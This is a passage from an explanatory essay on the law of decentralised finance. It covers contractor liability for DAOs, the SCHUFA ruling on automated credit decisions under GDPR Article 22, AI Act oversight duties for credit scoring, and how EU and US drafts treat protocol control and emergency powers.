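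The objection about incentives is strong. Suppose an extra check costs a contractor $20,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million error from 5 to 1 per cent. The check saves the DAO $40,000 a year on average. If the contractor pays nothing for errors, the check only adds to its costs, apart from any benefit to its reputation. The contractor would have to bear at least half of each loss to recover the cost of the check. Full liability could be excessive, because a small firm can't pay for a $50 million error and might refuse the work. A cap, such as one year's fees, would be a reasonable compromise if the contract set it in advance.

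A voluntary refund spares victims the time and cost of proving fault, but it is not an admission of fault and gives later victims no right to a refund. In April 2026, *rsETH Incident Funding Update* asked Aave's DAO to help restore the backing of KelpDAO's token after a theft that began in KelpDAO's bridge. Lido and Mantle were among the early contributors. Aave had its own reason to pay because the thieves had used the token as collateral on Aave.

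### When a credit score is the decision

The law also has to decide when human involvement is real. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. National Law Review explains that firms may make such decisions only under certain conditions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds firms even if nobody invokes it.

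In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. A bank had refused someone a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency what its score was based on. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision.

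The court disagreed, holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even though people could take part in the bank's process. Had the court ruled otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must inform the persons concerned* gives the practical consequence in its title. Michalsons notes that the German court still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

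The court set no percentage for strong reliance, and a refusal rate alone would be a poor test. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, loan officers phone the applicants and approve five because of facts the model lacked. At the other, officers accept every score, and the five approvals result from corrected typing errors. European data protection authorities ask in their guidelines whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and whether the review is more than a token gesture. A bank could support its case by planting wrong scores to test whether its officers catch them.

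The ruling would be hard to apply to the liquidation of the ether loan, even though no person takes part in it. The borrower would have to show that her blockchain records were personal data, identify someone responsible for processing them, and overcome the exception for contracts. SCHUFA's position resembles that of Chaos Labs, whose values Aave's contracts applied without a human decision, except that Chaos Labs set values for a whole market and SCHUFA scored one person.

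### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties that apply even when a person makes every final decision. It treats AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override its results and stop it. A lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

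These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 22 still applies in the meantime. From 20 November 2026, a revised EU consumer credit directive also gives applicants the right to ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias but doesn't mention algorithm aversion. That omission could be a mistake for lending, because the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already ignored too much good advice, and a warning about automation bias alone might make bankers like them ignore even more. A lender should measure how often its staff wrongly follow the software and how often they wrongly ignore it before training them to avoid either error.

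Most lending protocols fall outside this part of the Act because their fixed liquidation rules aren't AI and assess the collateral rather than the borrower.

### Control as a test for regulation

Human control can also bring a protocol under financial regulation. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since December 2024, exempts services that are "fully decentralised" and have no intermediary. It doesn't define the term, and it still applies if only part of a service is decentralised. On a strict reading, an exchange might lose the exemption if a single key can pause it, although a regulator would still have to identify who provided the service.

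American lawmakers tried to write a more detailed test in the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate digital assets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) explains that a Senate version of July 2026 combined the texts of two committees. Republicans revised it again in September.

The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) quotes the September test. Under that test, a protocol would count as non-decentralised if a person, or a group acting in concert, had authority to "control or materially alter" its functions, operation or rules. It would then have to register with the CFTC.

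| Question | EU regulation | Senate drafts of the Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | Yes | No |
| What takes a protocol outside the main rules? | Full decentralisation and no intermediary | No person or coordinated group with control |
| Does a token vote count as control? | No specific answer | Not by itself, if the voting system is decentralised |
| Do emergency powers count? | No specific answer | Not if they are limited and defined in advance |
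| Does it cover crypto lending? | No | Apparently not in September, when the DeFi provisions covered only spot and cash transactions |

The drafts are lenient toward voters. The July text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* treats participants in a decentralised governance system as separate persons unless they are under common control or have agreed to exercise control jointly. Three large holders who decide every vote but never coordinate would probably not count as a group. A system in which one holder could decide every vote alone, as Binance might at Lido, would be harder to fit within the definition of decentralised governance, which requires that no one person control participation.

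A DAO could also use a legal entity without losing its status, provided the entity had no centralised management. Delegating administrative tasks would not count as centralised management. This exception would probably cover a firm that pays approved grants, but less clearly a contractor who chooses interest rates, because choosing a rate takes judgement even within fixed limits.

### Whether the rules discourage emergency powers

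Bankless, a crypto media company, warned that one Senate draft might cover protocols with even minimal operator control, including those that use a multisig. If so, developers could avoid regulation by giving up the power to stop an attack. Suppose the power to pause a protocol saves depositors $3 million a year on average, registration costs the developers $2 million, and they receive a tenth of the saving through higher fees. Keeping that power would leave depositors and developers $1 million better off in total, but the developers would lose $1.7 million.

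The Senate drafts included an exemption meant to prevent this. According to Bankless, it covers security councils that take temporary emergency measures under rules set in advance. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) gives similar conditions for a related test of "coordinated control", which determines whether a network is centrally run. The measures must be pre-defined, transparent and limited, and no single actor may dominate them.

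Compound's pause guardian would probably meet these conditions, because several people share a power that covers only listed functions. Drift's council in April 2026 would probably not have met them, because any two members could hand the whole exchange to a new administrator. Arbitrum's freeze is a harder case, because the council had published no criteria for it. Such an exemption would give councils a good reason to publish criteria.

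Repairing a protocol raises a bigger legal problem than pausing it. Fixing Compound's 2021 bug required new code, and a small group that can install new code within an hour can clearly alter the protocol. Developers might therefore keep the power to pause but give up the power to repair quickly, which would leave users waiting for a vote while the protocol was partly shut down.

The July bill would also have protected stablecoin issuers and digital-asset service providers from private lawsuits if they put a short hold on a suspicious transaction in good faith, notified those concerned and kept records. It would not have required them to impose a hold.

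Badly drafted legal tests could push protocols to abandon emergency powers, but there is little direct evidence that this has happened. Balancer let its power to pause expire, but it did so to reassure users. Compound and Arbitrum have kept their emergency powers despite years of legal uncertainty. Ooki's founders did give up control with regulators in mind, but the CFTC sued the DAO anyway.

For now, protocols can't rely on the American exemption. The bill failed in a procedural vote on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes for and 50 against when it needed 60 to pass, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). The main obstacles were President Trump's crypto holdings and the payment of interest on stablecoins, not the control test.

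The SEC and the CFTC are writing rules under their existing powers. *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate* (Ullman and Wastler, 2026) notes that courts or later administrations could reverse such rules more easily than they could a statute. The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, thinks agencies could still achieve 80 per cent of the CLARITY Act's aims.

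Two House Democrats said on 1 December that they hoped to revive the bill in 2027, when their party will control both chambers. Moreno has said he would consider starting again from the version the House passed in 2025, so the Senate's wording on control and emergency powers may be dropped.
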